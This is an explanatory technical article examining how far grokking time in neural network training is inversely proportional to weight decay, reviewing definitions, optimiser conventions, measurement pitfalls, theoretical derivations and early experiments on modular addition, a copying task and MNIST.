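# Grokking time and weight decay: how far the inverse-proportional relation holds

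## What are grokking and weight decay, and what does the inverse relation say?

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which the network fits its training examples early, does badly on unseen examples, and becomes good at those only much later, often quite suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, and the network trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 training steps but needed close to a million to do the same on the other half.

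Weight decay is a common training technique that pulls every weight (an adjustable number in the network) a little towards zero at each step. It helped the most of the changes Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the others. Later in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued in *Omnigrok* that the weights have to shrink to a certain size before the network generalises. The number of steps this takes should therefore be inversely proportional to the weight decay, so halving the decay should double the number of steps. They reported first measurements that agreed with this relation. It is quite easy to test badly, so the definitions matter more than usual.

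### One run on modular addition

Most of the experiments use modular addition, where the network is given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2, as on a clock. The network trains on a fraction of the p² possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs that p = 113 gives. Every update used the whole training set, so one step is one pass through the data. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs, so training accuracy rose to 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Both accuracies then stayed flat until about step 9,400, but the sum of the squared weights was falling and a mechanism that does the addition with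 sines and cosines was forming inside the network. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the sum of squares and the test loss both dropped sharply, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The weight norm is the square root of that sum, which is written V. The norm does not fall from the start. In a similar experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) saw it rise sharply while the network memorised, peak near step 340, and then fall under weight decay. Test accuracy jumped while the norm was falling.

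The amount of training data also strongly affects when the jump happens. Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, trained on 30% of the pairs mod 97 and reached perfect training accuracy after about 200 steps and perfect test accuracy at 9,100. With 45% of the pairs, the two curves rose much closer together. On another task (composing permutations of five objects), Power and colleagues found that when the network had 25–30% of the data, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Comparisons across weight decays therefore need to hold the data fraction fixed, along with the initialisation scale α, the factor that multiplies the standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues had to raise α above 1 to get grokking on handwritten digits.

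The memorisation time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy passes a threshold, usually 99%. The grokking time, T_grok, is the first step, counted from the start of training, at which test accuracy passes a threshold. The grokking delay is T_grok − T_mem. In a typical run from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), T_mem was 800 steps and T_grok was 1,800, so the delay was 1,000 steps.

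Papers define grokking time differently and use different test-accuracy thresholds, including 90%, 95% and 99%. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the delay between fitting the training data and reaching the test threshold.

### Two ways to add weight decay

Training lowers a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network is, by moving the weights θ against its gradient ∇L. The learning rate η scales each move. Gradient descent with weight decay λ is

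θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a common choice in this field, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. Without gradient updates, the weights would shrink to 37% of their original size after 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they would still be at 90%.

For plain gradient descent, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss gives the same update, because it adds λθ to the gradient. This is called coupled decay, since the decay is part of the gradient. Multiplying the weights by (1 − ηλ) directly is called decoupled decay.

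For Adam, the optimiser most people use, it is a real difference. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero (marked by a hat), the weight moves by η·m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with a history of large gradients thus has its steps scaled down. With coupled decay, g includes λθ, so Adam scales the decay down too. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed to keep it out. In their version, AdamW, g is the gradient of the loss alone, and the update in its usual modern form is

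θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η·m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

Decoupled decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Under coupled decay, if two equal weights have √v̂ of 0.1 and 10, the first decays 100 times as strongly as the second.

There is no obvious reason for Adam with coupled decay to follow a 1/λ rule. Suppose a network has memorised its data so well that the gradient of the loss is practically zero. Then g is about λθ, so m̂ is about λθ and √v̂ is about λ|θ|. λ cancels in the update, and each weight moves towards zero by about η per step whatever λ is. In real runs the gradients never quite vanish, so the cancellation is not exact. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a result consistent with this argument, from an experiment using coupled decay on addition mod 31. Scaling a neuron's gradient and its decay by the same factor did not change the final solution, which depended on the ratio of the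 two.

Conventions for λ differ as well. Loshchilov and Hutter originally multiplied the weights by (1 − λ), without the learning rate, so λ = 1 would erase all the weights in one step. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) uses the form that is now usual, in which η multiplies λ. Some authors also leave out the ½ in the penalty, which doubles the decay. At a fixed learning rate, these differences only rescale λ by a constant, so they don't change how the time depends on λ. But the same value of λ may mean a different amount of decay in different papers.

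### The relation as a line of slope −1

The inverse relation says

T = C/λ

where C depends on everything else: the task, the data, the network, the learning rate. Taking logarithms gives log T = log C − log λ. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, then, the points should fall on a straight line of slope −1. A more general rule is T = C·λ⁻ᵃ, a line of slope −a, and a is the exponent. The inverse relation is the claim that a = 1. Two settings are enough for an estimate:

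a = log(T₁/T₂) / log(λ₂/λ₁)

Cutting λ tenfold makes the wait 10 times as long if a = 1, about 6 times as long if a = 0.8, and about 3 times as long if a = 0.5.

At λ = 0, the formula C/λ gives an infinite delay before generalisation. But Power and colleagues used plain Adam, without weight decay, in the well-known division run that they presented to show how late generalisation can begin. Something other than weight decay can therefore also make a network generalise, so C/λ can at best describe runs in which weight decay is the main cause of generalisation.

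T can stand for either the delay between memorisation and grokking, T_grok − T_mem, or the total time to grokking, T_grok. The delay is the natural choice, because the argument behind the relation is about weights shrinking after memorisation. Authors often plot T_grok instead, or switch between the two. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, derive a formula for T_grok − T_mem and then write its consequence as T_grok ∝ 1/λ. This makes little difference if T_mem is a tiny part of T_grok, as in the division run, where it was about a thousandth. But in the ten runs at λ = 1 that the same group used to test its delay law, T_mem averaged 840 steps and T_grok 1,840, so memorisation took up nearly half of the time.

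Here is a made-up case in which memorisation always takes 1,000 steps and the delay is exactly 1,000/λ:

| λ | T_mem | Delay | T_grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

T_grok is the delay plus a constant, here 1,000 steps, so the two can't both be exactly inverse to λ. If the delay has an exponent of exactly 1, T_grok grows 5.5 times over the first tenfold cut in λ and 9.2 times over the second, which gives exponents of 0.74 and 0.96. The first exponent is further from 1 because the constant is a larger share of T_grok when weight decay is strong and the delay is short. If T_grok were exactly inverse instead, going from 2,000 to 20,000 steps, the delay would go from 1,000 to 19,000 and its exponent would be 1.28. A published exponent somewhat off 1 may therefore reflect only whether steps were counted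 from the start of training or from the start of the delay.

### Why a good straight-line fit is not enough

A popular test of the inverse relation is to plot grokking time against 1/λ, fit a straight line and report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The relation requires a line through the origin, but the usual fit allows any intercept, so an R² near 1 is not enough to confirm it.

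In the delay-law paper's weight-decay sweep, Truong and colleagues found mean grokking times of 12,700, 4,900, 3,150 and 2,100 steps at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The straight line against 1/λ has an R² of 0.971. Yet, as they point out, a tenfold cut in λ made the wait only 6 times longer, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. The best line through the four averages is roughly T_grok = 880 + 1,180/λ, and the constant 880 keeps the increase below tenfold. This constant barely affects R², in part because the slowest setting sits far to the right on a 1/λ axis and pulls the line towards itself.

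Much of that constant looks like memorisation time. The paper does not list the delays for this sweep, but working back from its norm-adjusted times gives roughly 12,100 steps at λ = 0.1 and 990 at λ = 1. These delays give an exponent of about 1.09, from the same runs that gave 0.78.

Their fit for the learning rate is worse. A linear fit of T_grok against 1/η has an R² of 0.92 and an intercept of −10,689 steps. At the largest learning rate in the sweep, the line predicts grokking more than 5,000 steps before training begins, but the measured time was 840 steps. Truong and colleagues take the fit as confirming inverse proportionality, but the exponent for η from one end of the sweep to the other is about 1.6 rather than 1.

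A log-log fit, with an error range on the slope, directly tests whether grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay. Calculating the exponent between neighbouring settings also helps. In the weight-decay sweep, that exponent is about 0.87 for the weakest pair of decays and 0.58 for the strongest, so the points do not lie on one straight line.

### Runs that stop too early

Every run has a step budget, the number of steps after which it stops whether or not it has grokked. Power and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps for most of their experiments and a million for the division run that made grokking famous. With only 100,000 steps, they would have seen hardly any generalisation in that run.

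If T = C/λ and the budget is B steps, only runs with λ above C/B have time to grok. The apparent threshold in λ thus depends on the budget, and training for ten times as many steps would lower it by a factor of ten. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) accordingly treats the critical λ as a function of the maximum number of steps.

A limited training budget also biases the fitted exponent. Suppose three runs at λ = 0.1 would grok at 8,000, 11,000 and 14,000 steps, and the budget is 12,000. The average of the two that grok within the budget is 9,500 instead of 11,000. Since this happens mostly at low λ, where runs are slow, the line on the log-log plot is too flat and the exponent too small. A median is safer, provided that more than half of the runs grok within the budget and the rest are counted as slower than the budget.

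The obvious remedy is to train longer when weight decay is weak. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trains networks on modular addition and multiplication together, and raises the budget from 30,000 steps at λ = 1 to 250,000 at λ = 0.1. The networks needed about 45,000 steps to grok addition at λ = 0.2 and 98,000 at λ = 0.1. If every run had stopped at 30,000 steps, both settings would have been recorded as failing to grok.

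Stopping training too early can make delayed grokking look like a failure to grok. When Truong and colleagues held the weight norm 30% above the value at which their networks normally grok, no run had generalised by step 20,000, and they concluded in an earlier report that a high norm prevents grokking. By step 30,000, most of the runs had grokked. Similarly, in the delay-law paper's sweep, none of the ten runs at λ = 0.01 grokked within 15,000 steps. Grokking took 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1, so the inverse relation predicts about 127,000 steps at λ = 0.01, and the ten failures are not evidence against it.

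## Why would the wait be inversely proportional to weight decay?

The inverse relation rests on the idea that a network generalises once its weights are small enough. Liu and colleagues based this idea on how training and test loss depend on the weight norm.

### The L and U argument

They trained a network while rescaling its weights to a fixed norm after every step, then recorded the final training and test losses. Repeating this for many norms gives a curve for each loss. The training loss curve is shaped like an L. It is high when the norm is very small and close to zero everywhere above a certain point, since a network with larger weights can fit whatever one with smaller weights can. The test loss curve is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near one particular norm, w_c.

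In their simplest example, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a second network of the same shape, whose weights have the standard starting size. The training loss was near zero when the first network's weights were about that size or larger, and the test loss was lowest when they were about that size.

Now suppose the network starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c. Gradient descent soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The training loss is flat there, so its gradient is almost zero, and without some other force the network would stay where it is. If weight decay is the only force left, the norm at time t is

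w(t) = w₀·e^(−λt)

and it reaches w_c when

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / λ

This is the inverse relation, with ln(w₀/w_c) as the constant. The starting norm affects the wait far less than λ does because it appears only inside a logarithm. Raising w₀/w_c from 10 to 100 doubles the wait, whereas cutting λ tenfold makes it ten times as long.

If w₀ is already below w_c, there is no wait. When Liu and colleagues started the copying network with weights at half the standard size, it generalised quickly at every weight decay they tried, including zero. With weights at double the standard size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised slowly at λ = 0.03 and much faster at λ = 1.

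### Counting the steps

The time t in this derivation is continuous, and the learning rate does not appear. In real training, the norm after n steps of decay is (1 − ηλ)ⁿw₀. Setting this equal to w_c gives

n = ln(w₀/w_c) / (−ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

With η = 0.001, the numbers of steps are:

| λ | w₀/w_c = 2 | w₀/w_c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 2,303 |
| 0.1 | 6,931 | 23,026 |
| 0.01 | 69,315 | 230,259 |

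The approximation is never off by much more than one step in this table. The numbers depend only on the product ηλ, so halving the learning rate would double them, just as halving λ would.

In the copying task, Liu and colleagues used η = 0.0003, varied λ from 0.03 to 1, and started with weights at double the standard size. The network took the same number of steps to reach 95% training accuracy whatever the value of λ, but the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ. With w₀/w_c at about 2 and decoupled decay, the formula gives about 2,300 steps at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03, both within the 100,000 steps they ran.

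### The assumptions

The derivation needs three things to be true:

- After memorisation, the gradient of the training loss is negligible.
- w₀ and w_c are the same at every λ.
- Nothing except weight decay pushes the network towards a solution that generalises.

None of them holds exactly. Liu and colleagues themselves saw a delayed drop in test loss without any weight decay, in a network that predicted a molecular property, and they attributed it to some implicit form of regularisation.

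The critical norm also falls as λ rises. On modular arithmetic, Truong and colleagues found that the norm at the step where the network grokked was about 49 at λ = 3, 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. The learning rate hardly affected this norm. At λ = 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

A higher w_c at weak decay shortens the wait because the weight norm has less far to fall. For example, if the norm always started at 100, cutting λ from 3 to 0.3 would lengthen the wait 6.5 times rather than 10, giving an exponent of 0.81 on 1/λ.

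But w₀ also depends on weight decay. In modular addition the weights grow during memorisation, so the relevant starting norm is the one at memorisation rather than at initialisation, and weaker decay lets the weights grow more. In the delay-law sweep by Truong and colleagues, the norm at memorisation was about 116 at λ = 0.1 and 51 at λ = 1. After grokking it was about 44 and 16. Both norms more than doubled under the weaker decay, but the ratio between them only fell from 3.2 to 2.6. This would lower the exponent from 1 to about 0.93, a fairly small correction.

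With η = 0.001, the formula and the same two ratios give delays of about 9,700 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,140 at λ = 1, compared with the 12,100 and 990 estimated earlier. The predictions are about the right size, but too low at λ = 0.1 and too high at λ = 1. These errors are large enough to explain why the estimated delays gave an exponent of 1.09 rather than 0.93.

According to Liu and colleagues, arithmetic tasks are more complicated because w_c falls as the network learns. A network with an orderly internal representation of the numbers has a lower w_c than one with a random representation. They use this to explain why arithmetic networks grok from standard starting weights, while image classifiers usually don't.

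### What the gradient does after memorisation

The assumption of a negligible gradient can't be literally true, because weight decay alone would shrink all the weights towards zero and the network would lose its fit to the training data.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a case small enough to solve by hand. The model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. The weights then move along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards (1, 1), which takes a few hundred steps, and longer when the weight decay λ is smaller.

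On that line, the weights can be written as (1 − u, 1 + u), with u = 1 at the point (0, 2). Decay pulls both weights towards zero. The gradient cancels the part of this pull that would take them off the line, and what remains is

du/dt = −λu, so u = e^(−λt)

For test inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error is 2u², or 2e^(−2λt). It falls from 2 to 0.02 after a time of ln(100)/(2λ), about 2.3/λ, so the inverse relation holds for this model when λ is small. However, the weight norm falls only from 2 to 1.42 in that time. For that fall, the formula ln(w₀/w_c)/λ gives the correct dependence on λ but underestimates the wait at 0.34/λ, about a seventh of the real value, because most of the norm belongs to weights that the network needs.

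Musat proves that the same thing happens in smooth networks with a squared loss, in the limit of very weak decay. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to that set, so it can keep the weights on the set without moving them along it. Only weight decay moves them along the set, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a closely related result that includes the timescale. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps:

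dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

As the weight decay λ goes to zero, the path of the weights splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, it approaches the path that training would take without weight decay, which ends at some solution that fits the data. The second, slower phase becomes visible when time is measured in units of 1/λ. On this timescale, the weights approach a path that starts at that memorising solution and moves along the set of solutions, always reducing the norm. The equation for this limiting path does not contain λ.

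Suppose the network on the limiting path first generalises at time s on the new clock, which is s/λ in ordinary time. Since s depends on the data, the network and the starting weights but not on λ, the wait is inversely proportional to λ (a = 1) in the limit of weak decay. This argument doesn't require a fixed critical norm.

The L and U formula also gives a minimum for the wait in this limit. Weight decay alone would shrink the norm at rate λ. The gradient cancels part of this shrinkage, so the norm falls no faster than that, and reaching w_c takes at least ln(w₀/w_c)/λ. It can take much longer. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the known entries by about t = 1 and recovered the whole table by about t = 10,000, which is ten times 1/λ.

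I would not lean too heavily on this proof for the experiments in which grokking became famous, though.

The theorem requires that the weights settle when there is no weight decay. In classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that gets every training example right can always lower its loss by making its weights larger, so they never settle. The theorem therefore doesn't cover modular addition with cross-entropy loss. It also gives only the time at which the weight norm falls, and whether a smaller norm improves test accuracy depends on the task.

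### Discrete steps and other penalties

Gradient flow has no learning rate. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, work with ordinary gradient descent and find the product ηλ again. Their theorem covers a training loss plus λ times some penalty, which may be the squared norm but may also be, for example, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. After memorisation, the number of further steps needed to bring the penalty close to its minimum is

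D² / (ηλδ)

where D is the distance from the memorising weights to the nearest minimum of loss and penalty together, and δ sets how close is close enough. If D stays about the same as λ changes, the wait is inversely proportional to λ. The theorem requires small enough values of η and λ, and a loss that falls steeply enough around the starting weights for training to reach a good fit without travelling far.

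The penalty must also favour solutions that generalise. When it does, the inverse relation is not specific to the weight norm. Notsawo and colleagues trained networks on addition mod 97 with three different penalties, and with each, a smaller ηλ meant a longer delay.

### Large starting weights and the factor log α

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, object that the L and U curves don't explain why the network generalises. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by a power of c. A classifier picks the largest output, so its answers stay the same. Any classifier possible at a norm of 50 is therefore also possible at a norm of 100, so the norm can't by itself determine whether the network generalises.

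The paper's own explanation is based on how the weights change during training. Training starts from αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed set of weights for which the network outputs zero and α is a large number. When the weights are this large, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs a lot, so the network can fit the training data while that direction barely changes. In this phase it behaves like a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that combines fixed features without learning new ones.

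Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the weights, which stay close to αe^(−λt)θ̄. Once αe^(−λt) is down to about 1, tiny turns no longer suffice to fit the data, and the weights have to change direction substantially. This happens at

t = ln α / λ

which is the formula of Liu and colleagues with α in place of w₀/w_c. Lyu and colleagues prove that the change is sharp. For any small constant c, the network still matches the kernel solution at time (1 − c)·ln α/λ. By (1 + c)·ln α/λ, it has come close to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for the smallest norm (in regression) or the largest margin (in classification, where the margin measures how clearly the network gets its hardest training example right). Every optimum meets these conditions, but some other points do as well, so the proof stops short of showing that the network finds the best solution.

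The factor ln α also depends on λ, because the theorem describes a limit in which α grows without bound while λ shrinks in proportion to α⁻ᵖ for some fixed p. So ln α grows like ln(1/λ)/p, and the time is proportional to ln(1/λ)/λ. Reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 then makes the wait about 13 times as long instead of 10, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.12 on 1/λ.

If λ varies while the initialisation stays fixed, ln α is constant and the formula makes the wait proportional to 1/λ. This is the usual experiment, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the theorem requires α to grow as λ shrinks.

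One of their experiments roughly tests the formula at a moderate α. They trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped sharply after about a million. The formula gives ln(10)/(ηλ), or about 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four.

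Lyu and colleagues also show that the data determine whether the switch raises or lowers test accuracy. In one classification task, only 3 of 100,000 inputs mattered, and a simple network with 256 training examples went from poor to perfect test accuracy. They then built a task that suited the early solution better than the late one, and test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this "misgrokking". So ln α/λ is the time at which the network changes from one kind of solution to another, whether or not the change improves test accuracy.

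The proof covers binary classification with an exponential loss, which is closer to the usual grokking experiments than the regression setting of Boursier and colleagues. It excludes ReLU networks, the most common kind, because it requires smooth functions.

### Ridge regression, where the whole argument goes through

The results so far establish when the weights change, but not whether test performance improves. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove the full sequence for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay): early fitting, a long period of bad test performance, and eventual generalisation.

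Their model has m adjustable weights and n training examples, with m larger than n. The examples can constrain at most n directions in the space of weights. In the remaining directions, changing the weights has no effect on any training prediction, so the loss has no gradient there. If θ⊥ is the part of the weights that lies in these directions, then after t steps

θ⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ·θ⊥(0)

Here the assumption that decay acts alone is exactly true. The rest of the weights fit the training data at a speed that barely depends on λ when λ is small. But the random starting values in θ⊥ spoil the predictions on new examples until decay removes them.

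Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is above a small level ε, and t₂ the first at which the test error is below a level c. The theorem gives an upper bound on t₁ that does not contain λ, and this lower bound on t₂:

t₂ ≥ K / (4ηλ), with K = ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²) ]

In this formula, ν² is the variance of the starting weights and θ* is the set of true weights. σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. K is again the logarithm of a ratio, which compares the squared size of the leftover starting weights with the size at which they are no longer harmful.

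For normally distributed features, Xu and colleagues derive a tighter version:

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (8mε) ] / (2.02ηλ)

With the paper's default settings (n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, ε = 0.01), this comes to about 12,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 and 120,000 at λ = 0.00001. Multiplying the starting variance by ten adds only about 11,400 steps at the larger λ. The measured times followed the bound closely as λ changed. Two-layer ReLU networks trained to output zero showed the same pattern, though only qualitatively.

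A lower bound shows that the wait is at least proportional to 1/λ. Inverse proportionality also requires a matching upper bound, which the paper proves only when the correct output is always zero. For other targets, it proves that the model generalises eventually but not how soon. The proof also needs enough training examples, a small λ and a target that the linear model can match exactly, which rules out noisy labels.

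### A delay without weight decay

Linear models can also have a delay that has nothing to do with weight decay. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) train a linear "student" on the outputs of a linear "teacher", with normally distributed inputs. They count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The most important quantity is r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples.

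If r is below 1, the examples constrain every direction, and gradient descent eventually finds the teacher's weights unaided. Some directions are only weakly constrained, however. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss but count fully in the test loss, so the test loss crosses the threshold later. For a very small ε and no weight decay, the delay is

ln[1/(1 − √r)] / (2η(1 − √r)²)

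With η = 0.01, this is about 41 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. This case looks like a counterexample if one accepts accuracy defined by a threshold. Levi and colleagues call the sudden rise in accuracy an artefact of that definition, since both losses fall smoothly throughout.

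In this setting, weight decay pulls the student slightly away from the teacher's weights, so the test loss levels off at about λ²/(4(1 − r)³) instead of going to zero. As long as this floor is well below what the accuracy threshold requires, the wait is practically the same as without decay. At r = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the floor starts to affect the wait at around λ = 0.001, and with much stronger decay the student never reaches 95% test accuracy. The wait is not proportional to 1/λ on either side of that point.

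With r above 1, some directions are unconstrained, as in ridge regression, and the timescale is again 1/λ. (Xu and colleagues say this earlier work leaves out weight decay, but it has a section on it.) Generalisation is only partial, because decay erases the student's random weights in the unconstrained directions but can't supply the teacher's. The student's starting weights are as large as the teacher's, so the formula for the test loss implies that erasing them only halves the error in those directions. Xu and colleagues get full generalisation because their student starts with much larger weights than the teacher's, so nearly all of the error comes from the leftover starting weights, which decay removes.

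The two cases fit into one formula. In a linear model, take a direction in which the training loss has curvature h, meaning that the gradient grows by h for each unit of distance from the minimum. Gradient and decay together shrink the starting error in that direction at rate h + λ, so the wait is proportional to

1 / (h + λ)

The wait is inversely proportional to λ if h is zero, but hardly depends on λ if h is much larger than λ. With h = 0.01, cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 makes the wait 9.2 times as long, but cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it only 1.8 times as long. If the directions that delay generalisation are slightly curved instead of flat, a sweep over λ could therefore give an exponent near 1 at large λ and near 0 at small λ.

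### Why the proofs don't cover AdamW

Xu et al. and Notsawo et al. prove their theorems for plain gradient descent, while Lyu et al., Boursier et al., Musat et al. and Levi et al. use gradient flow. Most grokking experiments use AdamW, which none of these theorems covers.

This gap matters because in these proofs the gradient either vanishes in the directions that affect generalisation or is perpendicular to them, so only weight decay drives the slow phase. Adam scales each weight's step differently, which changes the direction of the overall step. A step that was perpendicular to the set of solutions generally no longer is, and the training loss can then also push the network along the set, with or against the decay. The rate at which the norm falls therefore has to be measured, even with decoupled decay.

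## What did the first tests on modular addition and MNIST find?

Liu and colleagues measured how the time to generalise depends on weight decay in the copying task, modular addition, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The inverse relation held across the full range tested in the copying task, over about two orders of magnitude in modular addition, and over only one on MNIST.

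| | Copying task | Addition mod 113 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | One-layer transformer | Three layers, 200 neurons wide |
| Training examples | 100 | About 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate η | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Initialisation scale α | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Test accuracy counted as generalising | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| Range of λ where T ∝ 1/λ held | 0.03 to 1 | About two orders of magnitude | About 0.1 to 1 |

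### The copying task

A student network learns to copy a teacher network, and both have five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution. The student trains on 100 examples and is tested on another 100.

The outputs are continuous, so accuracy has no natural definition. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01, so T_grok is the step at which 95 of the 100 test predictions are that close. As in the linear models of Levi and colleagues, such a cut-off can make generalisation look more sudden than it is. But it doesn't affect the exponent if the test error depends on time only through the product of time and λ, because a stricter cut-off then increases T_grok by the same factor at every λ.

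The paper names AdamW for the other two sweeps but plain Adam for this one, and doesn't say whether the decay was coupled. With coupled decay and a negligible loss gradient, λ would cancel out of Adam's update. Most of the student's weights start between −0.2 and 0.2, so at about η = 0.0003 per step, even the largest of these would halve in about 330 steps. The wait would then hardly depend on λ, but Liu and colleagues found that it did across a 33-fold range of λ. Either the decay was decoupled, or the loss gradient stayed large enough to set the scale of Adam's steps.

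They also recorded the weight norm when the student reached 95% test accuracy. These norms could be used to check whether w_c is the same at every λ, as the derivation assumes, but they discuss only the step counts in the text.

### Addition mod 113

Modular addition is a harder test of the relation, because the network starts from standard weights and nobody designed the task to make the norm matter. Liu and colleagues reused the transformer and training setup of Nanda and colleagues, which uses AdamW. They trained the network at a range of weight decays with four random seeds and recorded the step when test accuracy reached 100%.

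Grokking time T was inversely proportional to weight decay λ across roughly two orders of magnitude in both quantities. Some seeds consistently took longer than others, so C varied between seeds, but the relation T = C/λ appeared to fit each seed well, with an exponent near 1.

Nanda and colleagues saw similar differences between seeds. All five of their networks had memorised the training pairs by about step 1,400, but they generalised at different times. The starting norm is very unlikely to be the reason, because the network has more than 200,000 weights and the sum of their squares is almost the same for every random draw. The networks learned different solutions, each using its own handful of sine and cosine frequencies, which may partly explain the difference in timing.

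A threshold of 100% is strict. If the test set contains all the remaining pairs, as it did for Nanda and colleagues, a single mistake among about 8,900 answers delays T_grok. In their main run, test accuracy took about 4,600 steps to rise, and the threshold puts T_grok near the end of that rise.

#### Why the wait is so long

That same run also shows that the relation can hold when the simple derivation fails. About 8,000 steps passed between memorisation and the start of the rise. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay alone would shrink the weights about 3,000-fold over that time, but the norm fell only about threefold in the similar experiment by Truong and colleagues. The formula ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) gives about 1,100 steps for a threefold fall, roughly a seventh of the actual wait. The loss gradient must therefore have been counteracting the decay for most of that time.

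Liu and colleagues have a toy model of addition that allows for this. It tracks the weight norm and the "messiness" of the network's representation, meaning how far its internal encoding of the numbers is from an orderly line. After memorisation, weight decay lowers the norm until the training loss starts to rise. The network then creeps along the edge of the low-loss region while its representation becomes more orderly. The total time is

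t = (L + h·tan θ) / (ηλ)

where L is the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h is the change in messiness, and θ is the angle between the edge and the norm axis. L alone would give the simple formula. The second term can make the wait much longer, but it is also divided by ηλ, so the wait remains inversely proportional to λ. Using more training data makes θ smaller, which shortens the wait.

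For the run above, L + h·tan θ would have to be about 8, and the fall in the norm contributes only a little over 1 of that. In this model, most of the delay is the time the network takes to reorganise its representation, at a speed set by weight decay. But the model is a highly simplified version of a transformer, and Liu and colleagues did not fit it to the sweep.

#### How close to 1 is the exponent?

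The paper doesn't report a fitted exponent. Grokking time and λ each vary by "roughly two" orders of magnitude, which suggests an exponent near 1. But if each span could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 orders of magnitude, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22. The points for each seed narrow this range somewhat, but an exponent of 0.9 would still be hard to tell from 1 by eye. That exponent would make grokking time 63 times longer, instead of 100, when λ falls a hundredfold, a difference of only 0.2 on a logarithmic axis that spans two units.

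Including memorisation time in T_grok would also make the exponent slightly less than 1. With 1,400 steps of memorisation and a T_grok of 10,000 steps at λ = 1, a delay exactly inversely proportional to λ would give T_grok an exponent of 0.94 between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

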